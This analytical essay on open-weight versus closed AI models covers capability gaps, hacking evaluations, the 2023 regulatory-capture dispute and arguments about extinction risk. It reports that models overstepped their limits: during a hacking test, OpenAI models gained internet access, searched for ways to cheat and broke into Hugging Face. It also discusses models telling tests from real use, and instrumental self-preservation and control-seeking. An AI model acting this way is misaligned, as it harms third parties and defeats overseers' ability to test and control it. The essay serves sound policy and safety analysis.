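| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | 2026 | 5.7 months |
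| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not form a trend. AISI's gap narrowed, while Epoch's general gap grew slightly, and the groups used different tests.

For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far. They found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that one, and counted the days since. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from resampled test results. They treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the best model in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

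This rule is generous. When the researchers required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average gap grew from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5.

The average difference in scores over the whole period was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 11). Epoch AI gave two reasons why its estimates may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for public tests. Leading companies also do not always release their most capable closed models.

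AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones requiring more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as a model released nearly seven months before it.

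The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. It warned against drawing conclusions from the results about anything other than hacking.

Interconnects, an AI newsletter, objected more generally that the measured gap could differ from the one users experience. Epoch's index and the American government's comparisons both test models in simple standard set-ups, but developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools.

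The most capable closed models of spring 2026 had improved unusually sharply at hacking, and AISI did not claim that open models would soon match them. A later test suggests that open models still had not matched them by July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it six and seven times.

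On 41 tasks that involved attacking the software inside Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run code of its own choosing. The leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI described the results as preliminary.

The evaluators ran the American closed models with safeguards switched off to find out what they could do, but ordinary customers cannot use them that way. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an attacker, a weaker model that cooperates may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The gap in months between the open and closed models is therefore a poor measure of marginal risk. It is better evidence of how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare, which is how AISI used it.

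Price also affects the risk. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it resembled.

The broadest review of the research, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out of the Bletchley summit and drew on more than 100 experts. Its senior advisers included Hinton and three signatories of the joint statement (Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake), though advisers did not necessarily agree with everything in it. According to a summary by IISD, a policy research institute, the report found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model has open weights. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gap between leading open and closed models at less than a year.

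### Research and defence that needed open weights

Some safety research, such as work on a model's internal calculations, requires access to the weights. AISI reported that some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on such access. A downloaded model also stays the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment years later. Kapoor and colleagues noted that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them.

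Safeguards can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate people's online behavior, including abuse.

Researchers need a model's training data, as well as its weights, to find the source of its biases, but many developers of open-weight models do not publish that data. Without it, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data. The joint statement's signatories called for openness on a spectrum, and for these problems a developer could contribute more by documenting the data than by releasing another set of weights.

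Seger and colleagues thought supervised access could replace much of what researchers get from open weights. This would probably work for a large audit with a willing company. It is less likely to work for a doctoral student the company has never heard of, or for a critic it would rather not help. Researchers can also do a lot with models that are a year or two old, so science can benefit without the release of the most capable model. But a finding about an older model may not apply to a newer one.

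Open weights also helped defenders in July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face said the system carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Earlier attackers had used AI for individual jobs such as writing fraudulent emails, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

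Staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first sent the material to leading models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' safety filters blocked it because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face said that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model locally meant no stolen passwords or attack data left the company.

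Hugging Face's business is built around open models, so it had an interest in giving this account. OpenAI had no such interest, and it confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with its own open-source models when the two companies' teams made contact. OpenAI also confirmed that its own models had carried out the intrusion, so keeping their weights private had not prevented the attack. The models had gained internet access during a test of their hacking ability and searched for information that would help them cheat.

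This is only one incident, and it is better evidence that defenders should have a capable local model ready than that developers should release every model. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving vetted investigators a less restricted service, but the investigators would still have to send sensitive data to another company. The open model helped because Hugging Face could run it privately and without filters, and an attacker would value it for the same reasons.

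### Whether open releases spread power

The signatories also expected openness to stop a few firms from gathering too much power. In 2023 David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker objected that "open" AI can strengthen large firms instead. A start-up with free weights still needs chips to run them, and it will often rent those from one of the same few firms. When a large firm releases a model, outside developers may build tools around it and improve it without pay, and the firm can use their work in its own products.

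Citing Widder's group, Kapoor and colleagues accepted that open models were unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for computing power and specialised hardware. They expected concentration to fall instead among companies that build products on top of models. At cloud prices in early 2024, training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million. A company that downloads the weights avoids that cost and can adapt the model to its own needs.

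They also expected variety among models to offer some protection. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used processors exposed a huge number of computers. But open models add variety only if people change the models they download, since products running the same unmodified model would share its faults.

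The reply addresses part of the objection. Open weights help outsiders compete in using AI much more than in making it. Outsiders also remain dependent on large firms, which can withhold the weights of their next model. Meta was the most prominent company behind open release in 2023, but Epoch AI's data list its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API.

### Which parts of the claim hold, and for which capabilities

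There is good evidence that outside researchers can do useful safety work with open weights that they could not do through an interface. This evidence does not show that openness is "essential" to safety in general, as the joint statement's argument requires. Whether openness makes AI safer from misuse depends on the capability.

The clearest case against open release is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues applied the same six steps to it and found a considerable marginal risk. People had faked such images with Photoshop for years, but open image models made it much easier for unskilled people to target a particular person, and there were already real victims. Developers of closed image models can enforce restrictions, but users of open models can easily get around them. Many of the open models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so restricting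 their spread is no longer realistic. Platforms can still remove the images and the models adapted to make them.

There is evidence that open models help both defenders and attackers in hacking, but no measurement of which they help more. They have helped defenders, as at Hugging Face, and can now carry out simulated attacks that would have been beyond any open model of 2023. Kapoor and colleagues' finding of low marginal risk covered only one type of hacking as of early 2024, so it does not apply to current models.

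The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies, by Mouton and by Patwardhan, in which language models were not significantly better than the internet as a source of the information an attacker would need. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the best now outperform PhD-level experts at solving problems in the laboratory, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

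Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons, though the tests did not demonstrate this danger either. A developer who releases a model's weights cannot rely on such safeguards staying in place. The measurements above do not establish that open models are less than a year behind in biology too, but if they are, their developers will face the same uncertainty with fewer options.

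None of this evidence tests whether open models reduce the risk of losing control of AI, the danger that most worried Bengio and Hinton. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly left AI takeover scenarios out of their analysis, and measurements of hacking skill are weak evidence of whether a model would resist correction. Open weights could help by letting more researchers study why models misbehave. They could also make a mistake permanent, because a developer can't withdraw them after release as it can a closed model. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability might go unnoticed before release.

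## The charge that extinction warnings served large companies

In the days before the summit, LeCun and Ng argued that large AI companies could cite fears of human extinction to win rules that would cripple open models. Hinton, Hassabis and Musk had replied by 31 October, and most of the exchange took place on the social network X.

### From Ng's newsletter to Hinton's reply

Ng made this charge before the dispute began. In *Feel the Fear!* (2023), the Halloween issue of his newsletter The Batch, dated 25 October, he wrote that sensationalist claims about extinction would cause serious harm. He also wrote that some lobbyists for large companies were trying to convince policymakers that AI was dangerous enough for governments to license large models, and that some of those companies would prefer not to compete with open source.

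He did not doubt that many worried people were sincere, but he thought others stood to gain financially. Individuals could earn speaking fees, non-profits could raise funds, and legislators could attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies.

The row on X started on 29 October with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. In a post reproduced by DailyAI, Tegmark asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Sunak and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen for realising that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the case for existential risk. He credited that case to Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, among others.

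LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting regulatory capture. He told Tegmark that "You, Geoff, and Yoshua" were giving ammunition to people who were lobbying for a ban on open AI research. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* quoted his warning that a small number of companies would control AI if the fearmongering succeeded. He was also worried about culture. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quoted his view that AI systems would come to hold all human knowledge, and that only open platforms could reflect all of it.

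The Australian Financial Review published an interview with Ng the next day, under a headline repeated in Best of AI's summary, *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023). Ng told the newspaper that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he thought two bad ideas, that AI could wipe people out and that burdensome licensing would make it safer, had combined into a "massively, colossally dumb" one. He favoured "thoughtful regulation", and he named no company or executive, as Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) pointed out.

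Most of the replies came on 31 October. Hinton wrote that Ng was calling the idea of extinction from AI "a big-tech conspiracy", and that his own departure from Google to speak freely about the threat did not fit that theory. He also sarcastically proposed open-sourcing nuclear weapons to make them safer. Musk commented that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not from a start-up in a garage.

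Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said and that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He listed three kinds of risk: present harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of controlling very capable systems. He wanted to start discussing rules for superintelligent AI well before anyone built it. He also described misuse as a question of "proliferation" and access to the systems. LeCun feared rules on access because open-weight models are available to anyone.

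VentureBeat cited an article Bengio had written a few days earlier for the Canadian newspaper the Globe and Mail, in which he explained his growing apprehension about AI and said that it kept him awake at night. He was not responding to Ng's interview, which had not yet come out.

LeCun wrote to Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. On 1 November he clarified that he opposed regulation of research and development, especially "arbitrary limits on computation levels". He accepted regulation of products and thought it necessary for life-critical ones such as driving assistance.

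### Whom LeCun addressed and whom he named

Press accounts of LeCun's post of 29 October contradict each other. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future controlled by a few* reported that he addressed Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and accused Altman, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, of lobbying. CNBC's report, which NBC Chicago carried, named Amodei instead of Sutskever and said LeCun accused the executives of giving ammunition to people who wanted bans. Mint's *DeepMind chief defends AI warning* (2023) also reported that he accused industry leaders of supplying the ammunition.

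LeCun's post was a reply to Tegmark, who had addressed him by name that day and had brought up corporate lobbying. The "you" in "You, Geoff, and Yoshua" means Tegmark, because LeCun lists Hinton and Bengio separately. The executives he accused of lobbying were Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

According to LeCun, the executives were lobbying, and Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were helping them, though Hinton and Bengio did not mean to. Accounts that merged the two groups left out his view that scientists could contribute to regulatory capture while being entirely honest.

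### Lying, mistaken or merely useful

The charge combined three claims that need different evidence: that executives lied about the danger, that they were sincere but wrong, and that the warnings helped established companies regardless of what anyone believed.

LeCun made the last two claims and backed away from the first. After the Australian interview appeared, he joked that "at least *one* Big Tech company" was releasing open models "and not lying about AI existential risk", implying that others were lying. But he then wrote that lying was "a big word that I haven't used", and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", VentureBeat reported. He thought they exaggerated the risk because they wrongly expected superhuman AI soon and trusted themselves with the technology more than they trusted the public. In an undated post from about the same period, in a collection on Hugging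 Face, he wrote that he knew Hassabis, at least, was sincere.

It is less clear whether Ng accused anyone of lying. The newspaper used the word in its headline, Business Insider repeated it in its summary of the interview, and VentureBeat put it in quotation marks. But in the remarks that Business Insider and SiliconANGLE quoted directly, Ng doesn't use the word and talks instead about companies "creating fear". A company can create fear by exaggerating, choosing its examples or publicising what its staff honestly believe. Ng had explicitly allowed in his newsletter five days earlier that such fears could be sincere, so Hinton's phrase "big-tech conspiracy" made Ng's position sound more sweeping than it was.

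Other critics also made the charge without accusing anyone of dishonesty. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, wrote during the exchange that existential risk was a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to promote its products and strengthen its position. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), an essay from the same month, accepts that people who fear catastrophe "mean the words they use" but blames a powerful tech elite for amplifying them.

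### Whether executives believed what they said

To show that an executive lied, a critic would need evidence that he privately thought the danger was small, such as an email or a colleague's account. LeCun and Ng produced no such evidence.

There is some evidence of sincerity, at least for Altman. In February 2015, months before he and others founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A late 2024 essay in the Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist who covers the industry, quoted this and argued that founders' statements from a decade earlier are a better guide to their beliefs than what they said once they had companies to protect. The journalist had also asked an employee of one of the leading companies, who had discussed the risk privately with the founders, whether they took it seriously. The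 employee replied that it was "usually" a genuine concern. This anonymous account comes from inside the industry, so it deserves only moderate weight.

Altman's later statements are harder to interpret. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he did not think humanity would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 does not mention extinction. One reader of the newsletter replied that this was how someone would behave if they had talked up extinction to attract money and then dropped the subject when it became inconvenient. But Altman may also have changed his mind as the technology developed.

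The claim that the executives were sincere but mistaken has two parts, and the evidence is stronger for their sincerity. Whether they were mistaken depends on technical questions about what future systems could do, which cannot be resolved by examining lobbying.

### What the companies asked of lawmakers

Few people disputed that the companies lobbied. A user-written note on X from 29 October, preserved as Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), defended LeCun by linking to a news report about the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that July. But companies can also lobby for weaker rules for themselves, so evidence of regulatory capture has to come from what they requested.

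The strongest evidence for the charge is Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, in which he proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. This matches Ng's description of lobbyists asking for licences. Critics had noticed the conflict of interest well before October. An essay on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued that industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed rules that would "further cement their power".

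Altman also told the senators that new laws should not stop smaller companies, researchers and open source projects from innovating. Later that month he and two colleagues wrote that models below a significant capability threshold should not need licences or audits. On paper, the requirements would therefore have fallen on OpenAI and a handful of rivals.

Such an exemption would protect a start-up that trains a small model, which is roughly Musk's point about the garage. It would do less for a start-up that builds its product on a large model somebody else gives away. If a licensing agency had stopped Meta from publishing the weights of a future Llama model, companies that had never trained a large model would have lost access to one. This makes LeCun's objection to limits on computation easier to understand, because Meta was the company most likely to release an open model above the limit.

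The other two companies asked for different things. Google and Google DeepMind told the US Commerce Department in June 2023 that they preferred to leave regulation to existing agencies, with technical guidance from a central body, rather than create a "Department of AI". Amodei told senators in July that the government should set up a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models. Compulsory tests could be expensive for a small developer, and a failed test could prevent an open release, but requiring tests is not the same as requiring licences. LeCun accused all three executives without distinguishing between their positions.

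OpenAI had also tried to weaken regulation. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials against automatically classifying general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high risk under the EU's planned AI Act. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. The Obsolete Newsletter called the bill the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States.

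A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors might have been expected to welcome that bill. Opposing it does not fully rebut the charge, since a company could still want a different law that it had helped to write. But the record looks more like companies resisting rules that would cost them money and supporting rules they found acceptable than like a steady campaign to use fear to bring about licensing requirements.

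The Obsolete Newsletter raised another objection to versions of the charge aimed at "Big Tech" in general. If extinction warnings served the largest technology companies, their leaders should have been repeating them, but most played them down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people in all areas. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Among current leaders of very large technology firms, the newsletter found only Musk stating explicitly that AI could end humanity.

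This counts against Ng and Whittaker, who spoke of large technology companies as a class, more than against LeCun, who named three people who had all signed the extinction statement. But even the leaders of companies that sold closed models disagreed with one another. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said before the summit that existential risk was not a productive subject for public policy.

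### Scientists with no company to protect

Hinton offered his resignation from Google as evidence against the conspiracy theory. He gave up a position at one of the companies that supposedly benefited from the warnings so that he could make them, which is good evidence that he believed them. He was not accusing Google of silencing him or behaving badly. In December 2025 he said the company had acted "fairly responsibly" while he was there, up to 2023, according to Sun (2025).

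Bengio worked at the University of Montreal and had not taken a job at a large technology company. According to Fortune (2023), he told the Associated Press in May 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, though more optimistic, and that governments needed to take both short-term and long-term dangers seriously. Russell was also an academic. Ng's point about speaking fees and donations could apply to such researchers, but prominent sceptics also get attention and invitations.

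Hinton and Bengio would still have been warning governments about extinction in 2023 even if Altman and Hassabis had said nothing, so companies did not simply invent the fear.

Their independence does not rebut LeCun's main complaint, because he had already accepted that Hinton and Bengio were helping the companies inadvertently. An honest warning from a famous scientist is more useful to a lobbyist than one from a chief executive because the scientist has nothing to sell. If a licensing law entrenched OpenAI, it would do so regardless of why Hinton had supported it.

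Tegmark objected that existential risk was a separate question from open source, according to LeCun's own summary of their exchanges in the Hugging Face collection. The two questions are logically separate, but they were politically connected because restrictions on releasing powerful models were among the remedies under discussion. A scientist who warns a prime minister about extinction can foresee that the prime minister may adopt such restrictions. It was fair for LeCun to ask Hinton and Bengio to consider that effect, and for them to reply that some concentration of power would be acceptable if the danger was real.

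### Meta's interest in open models

LeCun worked for Meta, which gained from the policy he was defending. The Decoder suggested that Meta wanted its models to become an operating system for AI applications, much as Google's Android is for phones. Meta could then earn money from additional services, and developers who benefited from a widely shared standard would be on its side. Rules against open release would have threatened such a plan.

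The Decoder nevertheless thought LeCun was speaking for himself. He was eminent enough to choose his employer, and he may have persuaded Meta to release its models openly. He wrote that enthusiasm for the first Llama model had convinced Meta's leaders that the benefits of openly releasing Llama 2 would greatly outweigh the risks. If he held his views before Meta adopted this strategy, the strategy cannot have caused them.

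Meta had a commercial interest in calming fears about AI even before it released Llama. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as recounted by The Obsolete Newsletter, Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought along some of his researchers, including LeCun. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that the push into AI by companies like Facebook would harm the world.

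Ng's interest, through AI Fund's start-ups, was less direct. In his newsletter, he described students who had been put off AI by talk of extinction. One of the start-ups, Kira Learning, designed the courses those students took. That December, Ng also told senators about "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023).

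### Why a motive does not settle whether a claim is true

A locksmith who tells a customer her lock is weak has something to sell. She has good reason not to take his word for it, but the lock may still be weak, and she can find out by examining it.

Probability makes the point more exact. How far a statement should change a listener's mind depends on how much likelier the speaker was to make it if it were true than if it were false:

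P(speaker gives the warning | the risk is serious) ÷ P(speaker gives the warning | the risk is not serious)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive who profits from alarm would give the warning with probability 0.9 if the risk were serious and 0.8 if it were not. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.1, so the warning should hardly change a listener's mind. For a scientist who loses a good job by speaking out, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.1, a ratio of 6. A financial motive can lower the ratio towards 1, the point at which the warning carries no information. The warning would count as evidence against the risk only if the ratio fell below 1, and a wish for profit gives no reason to expect that.

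The same discount applies to reassurance from Meta's chief scientist or from an investor in start-ups. A listener who discounts everyone with money at stake still has the arguments and the testimony of people who had less to gain, though those people also disagreed with one another. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to disregard Altman's signature as evidence of extinction risk and to read any licensing proposal from OpenAI with suspicion, but it does not show how dangerous AI is.

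### Abeba Birhane's talk on 31 October

On the day Hinton replied to Ng, Abeba Birhane made a similar charge at the AI and Society Forum in London, in a session on large datasets and the spread of hate. Birhane, a researcher who advised the Mozilla Foundation on AI accountability, had signed the joint statement. According to Computer Weekly, she said that talk of extinction had no scientific basis and acted as a smokescreen for companies that wanted to evade responsibility. She called existential risk a "non-existent" issue and said that the people who develop and deploy the technology were driving discussion of it.

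Her evidence was about harm AI systems were already doing. She had audited training datasets and found that hateful and aggressive content increased as the datasets grew, contrary to the common assumption that good and bad material would balance out. She also described a model that had written a scientific paper on the health benefits of eating crushed glass, with nutritional information. She said companies were racing to build the biggest model and left little time to audit what they released.

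Birhane and LeCun agreed that extinction warnings were baseless and convenient for AI companies, but they feared opposite results. LeCun expected the warnings to lead to too much regulation of research, which would hurt open developers, including Meta. Birhane thought the warnings helped companies escape responsibility for their products. Her criticism of firms that build ever larger models on poorly examined data applied to Meta as much as to OpenAI.

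Both outcomes could happen together if a government licensed future models because of a hypothetical catastrophe and did nothing about a biased system already in use. But evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Altman's licensing proposal supports LeCun's fear but gives little support to Birhane's, while OpenAI's lobbying over the AI Act supports hers more than his. Birhane's audits are good evidence that present systems cause harm, but they do not address whether later systems could cause extinction or why executives said they could.

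### The charge in 2025 and 2026

According to The Obsolete Newsletter, critics on the left popularised the charge, and by late 2024 the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance were making versions of it. Ng repeated it in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2025 letter in The Batch. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open models, and that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors.

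In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out by AI "without substantial human intervention". According to a later account in Fortune, Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into around 30 organisations. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded on X by urgently calling for regulation. LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him and using dubious studies to frighten everyone so that governments would regulate open source models out of existence.

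LeCun had reason to be wary, since Anthropic was the main source for the account of the incident and had an interest in how lawmakers received it. But the attackers had used a closed model, so the incident was weak support for restricting open ones. It also involved people misusing AI, and Anthropic did not present it as proof that AI would cause extinction.

OpenAI has confirmed that its own models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This makes the capability Anthropic described harder to dismiss, because belief in largely autonomous hacking no longer depends on claims by Anthropic, which LeCun accuses of seeking regulatory capture. It does not verify Anthropic's account of the earlier attack.

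Ng was still making the charge in August 2026, when he said in a video interview that a "handful" of large laboratories had been "very loud voices of fear-mongering around AI", as summarised in The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). He explained the incentive more fully than he had in 2023, arguing that a company that spends billions training a model is in trouble when somebody else releases a comparable one free, and that incumbents can afford the cost of regulation more easily than newcomers. He also accused companies of cherry-picking incidents.

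The incentive is real, and it has probably grown as open models have stayed only months behind closed ones. But The AI Wire described Ng's remarks as assertions about motives rather than demonstrated facts, and noted that he runs several AI ventures himself. The charge would be stronger with evidence that a specific company exaggerated a specific risk and then asked for a rule that hurt its open competitors more than itself. Altman's licensing proposal of May 2023 is still the closest match, but it exempted smaller models.

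## The scientific arguments against extinction risk

LeCun and Ng also had scientific reasons, separate from their claims about lobbyists, for thinking extinction unlikely. LeCun's case rests on a design for thinking machines that he proposed in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In July 2023 he gave a lecture at MIT, *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), on how engineers could make such machines safe. That June he and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, had debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research "poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). The host, Griffiths (2023), interviewed all four beforehand.

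LeCun told his MIT audience there was "no question" that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain, though he said this would take years to decades. He disagreed with Bengio and Hinton about how such machines would come about and whether people could control them.

1. Language models lack abilities that human-level intelligence requires, and making them bigger will not supply those abilities.
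2. Human-level AI will therefore need a different design, which nobody has built yet.
3. Engineers can give that design objectives and guardrails that keep it obedient.
4. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, so nothing will push an obedient machine to turn on people.
5. People will build it gradually, test it, and abandon it if they cannot make it safe.

LeCun's argument depends heavily on his claim that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He told Griffiths that the chatbots of the day were "intrinsically unsafe", and that if scaling them up did lead to human-level intelligence, the resulting systems would be unsafe too. So if he was wrong about scaling, he had already conceded part of his opponents' case.

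Researchers can test what current language models are able to do, but they cannot yet test whether guardrails would hold in a machine cleverer than its designers, or whether such a machine would seek control. Any claim about whether people would stop in time is a prediction about companies and governments, and both sides can cite historical examples.

### Whether language models can plan

The language models LeCun criticised are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. LeCun wrote on his MIT slides that they were good for first drafts and help with code, but bad at reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as search engines.

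In his 2022 paper, LeCun gave two main reasons why scale would not be enough. Predicting the next token works for text because a model can assign a probability to every word in a dictionary, but no model can list every possible next frame of a video. The models also had no way to compare several courses of action and search for the best one. He wrote that specifying a goal on the fly in such a model was "essentially impossible".

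At MIT he added a mathematical argument. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct about 37 per cent of the time and one of 500 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

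The algebra is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, that *e* stays the same, and that a model never recovers from an error. The last assumption matters most. If a model that has gone wrong corrects itself with probability *r* at each step, the share of time it spends on track settles at *r* ÷ (*e* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. With the same 1 per cent error rate and a 10 per cent chance of recovery, that share is about 91 per cent, however long the task. People also finish long jobs by noticing and correcting their mistakes.

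The formula predicts that success rates should fall steeply as tasks get longer. The British government's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, described earlier, is one test of this. Together, the two most reliable closed models completed it in 13 of 20 attempts, or 65 per cent. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, that would imply a success rate of about 98.7 per cent per step. If each run were 100,000 tokens long (an invented figure), it would imply about four uncorrected errors per million tokens. So the models either make very few serious errors or recover from most of them.

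These results contradict the claim that language models cannot plan, at least for work done on a computer. They also contradict the claim that nobody can set them a goal, since the testers gave them goals. The Firefox attacks described earlier are further evidence against LeCun's view, because they required tool use, which he thought language models were bad at.

LeCun could reply that developers have changed the models since 2023. He noted in his slides that a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token. Developers have since trained models to write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more computation for harder questions. This brings them closer to the deliberate reasoning he said was missing. But the models still write one token at a time, so this hardly seems like the major redesign he thought necessary. He also told Griffiths he would bet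 that autoregressive language models would disappear within five years. That prediction runs until June 2028, and as of October 2026 it looks unlikely to come true.

LeCun's claim about the physical world has survived better. He argued that much of common sense comes from dealing with things and people and appears in no text. His favourite comparison was with a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Mitchell made a similar point about babies, who learn by acting on the world, while a language model only receives text. A simulated network attack does not test any of this, because nearly everything in it reaches the model as text. But a system does not need physical skills to do serious damage through computers, so this limitation is less reassuring than it would be if the feared system were a robot.

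Hinton and Bengio had looked at the same models and become alarmed. Hinton was responding to the rapid progress of language models and the advantages of digital intelligence as it scales, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. One advantage, Bengio explained to Griffiths, is that computers can share what they learn in a way that people cannot. LeCun said that Hinton had once expected human-level AI in 50 to 100 years and now thought it might take about 20.

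Bengio agreed with much of LeCun's criticism of current systems, but the two differed on how safe it was to assume that the faults would last. Bengio said that these systems lacked the ability to deliberate before acting, and he did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself. But he noted that recent advances had come from more computing power and data, without any new scientific idea, and that many people were working on what was still missing. Finding it might take a few years or decades, and he asked whether anyone could take that chance.

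### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun's best-known argument is that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. Humans compete for dominance because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, as baboons and chimpanzees did. He told Griffiths that orangutans are also intelligent but have no desire to dominate anybody. Among humans, the cleverest people are usually not the ones who most want to lead. In his view, intelligence is separate from the wish for power, and engineers can build intelligent machines without that wish.

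This is a good answer to someone who thinks that a clever machine will automatically become ambitious, but Bengio's argument was different. He told Griffiths that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, because an agent has to survive until it has achieved that goal. Controlling its surroundings, including the people in them, may be useful for the same reason. Researchers call such subgoals instrumental because the agent pursues them as a means to something else. According to the New Statesman, Hinton also thought that AI systems would seek more control to achieve the goals people gave them, though he accepted that nobody knew what motives, if any, existing systems had.

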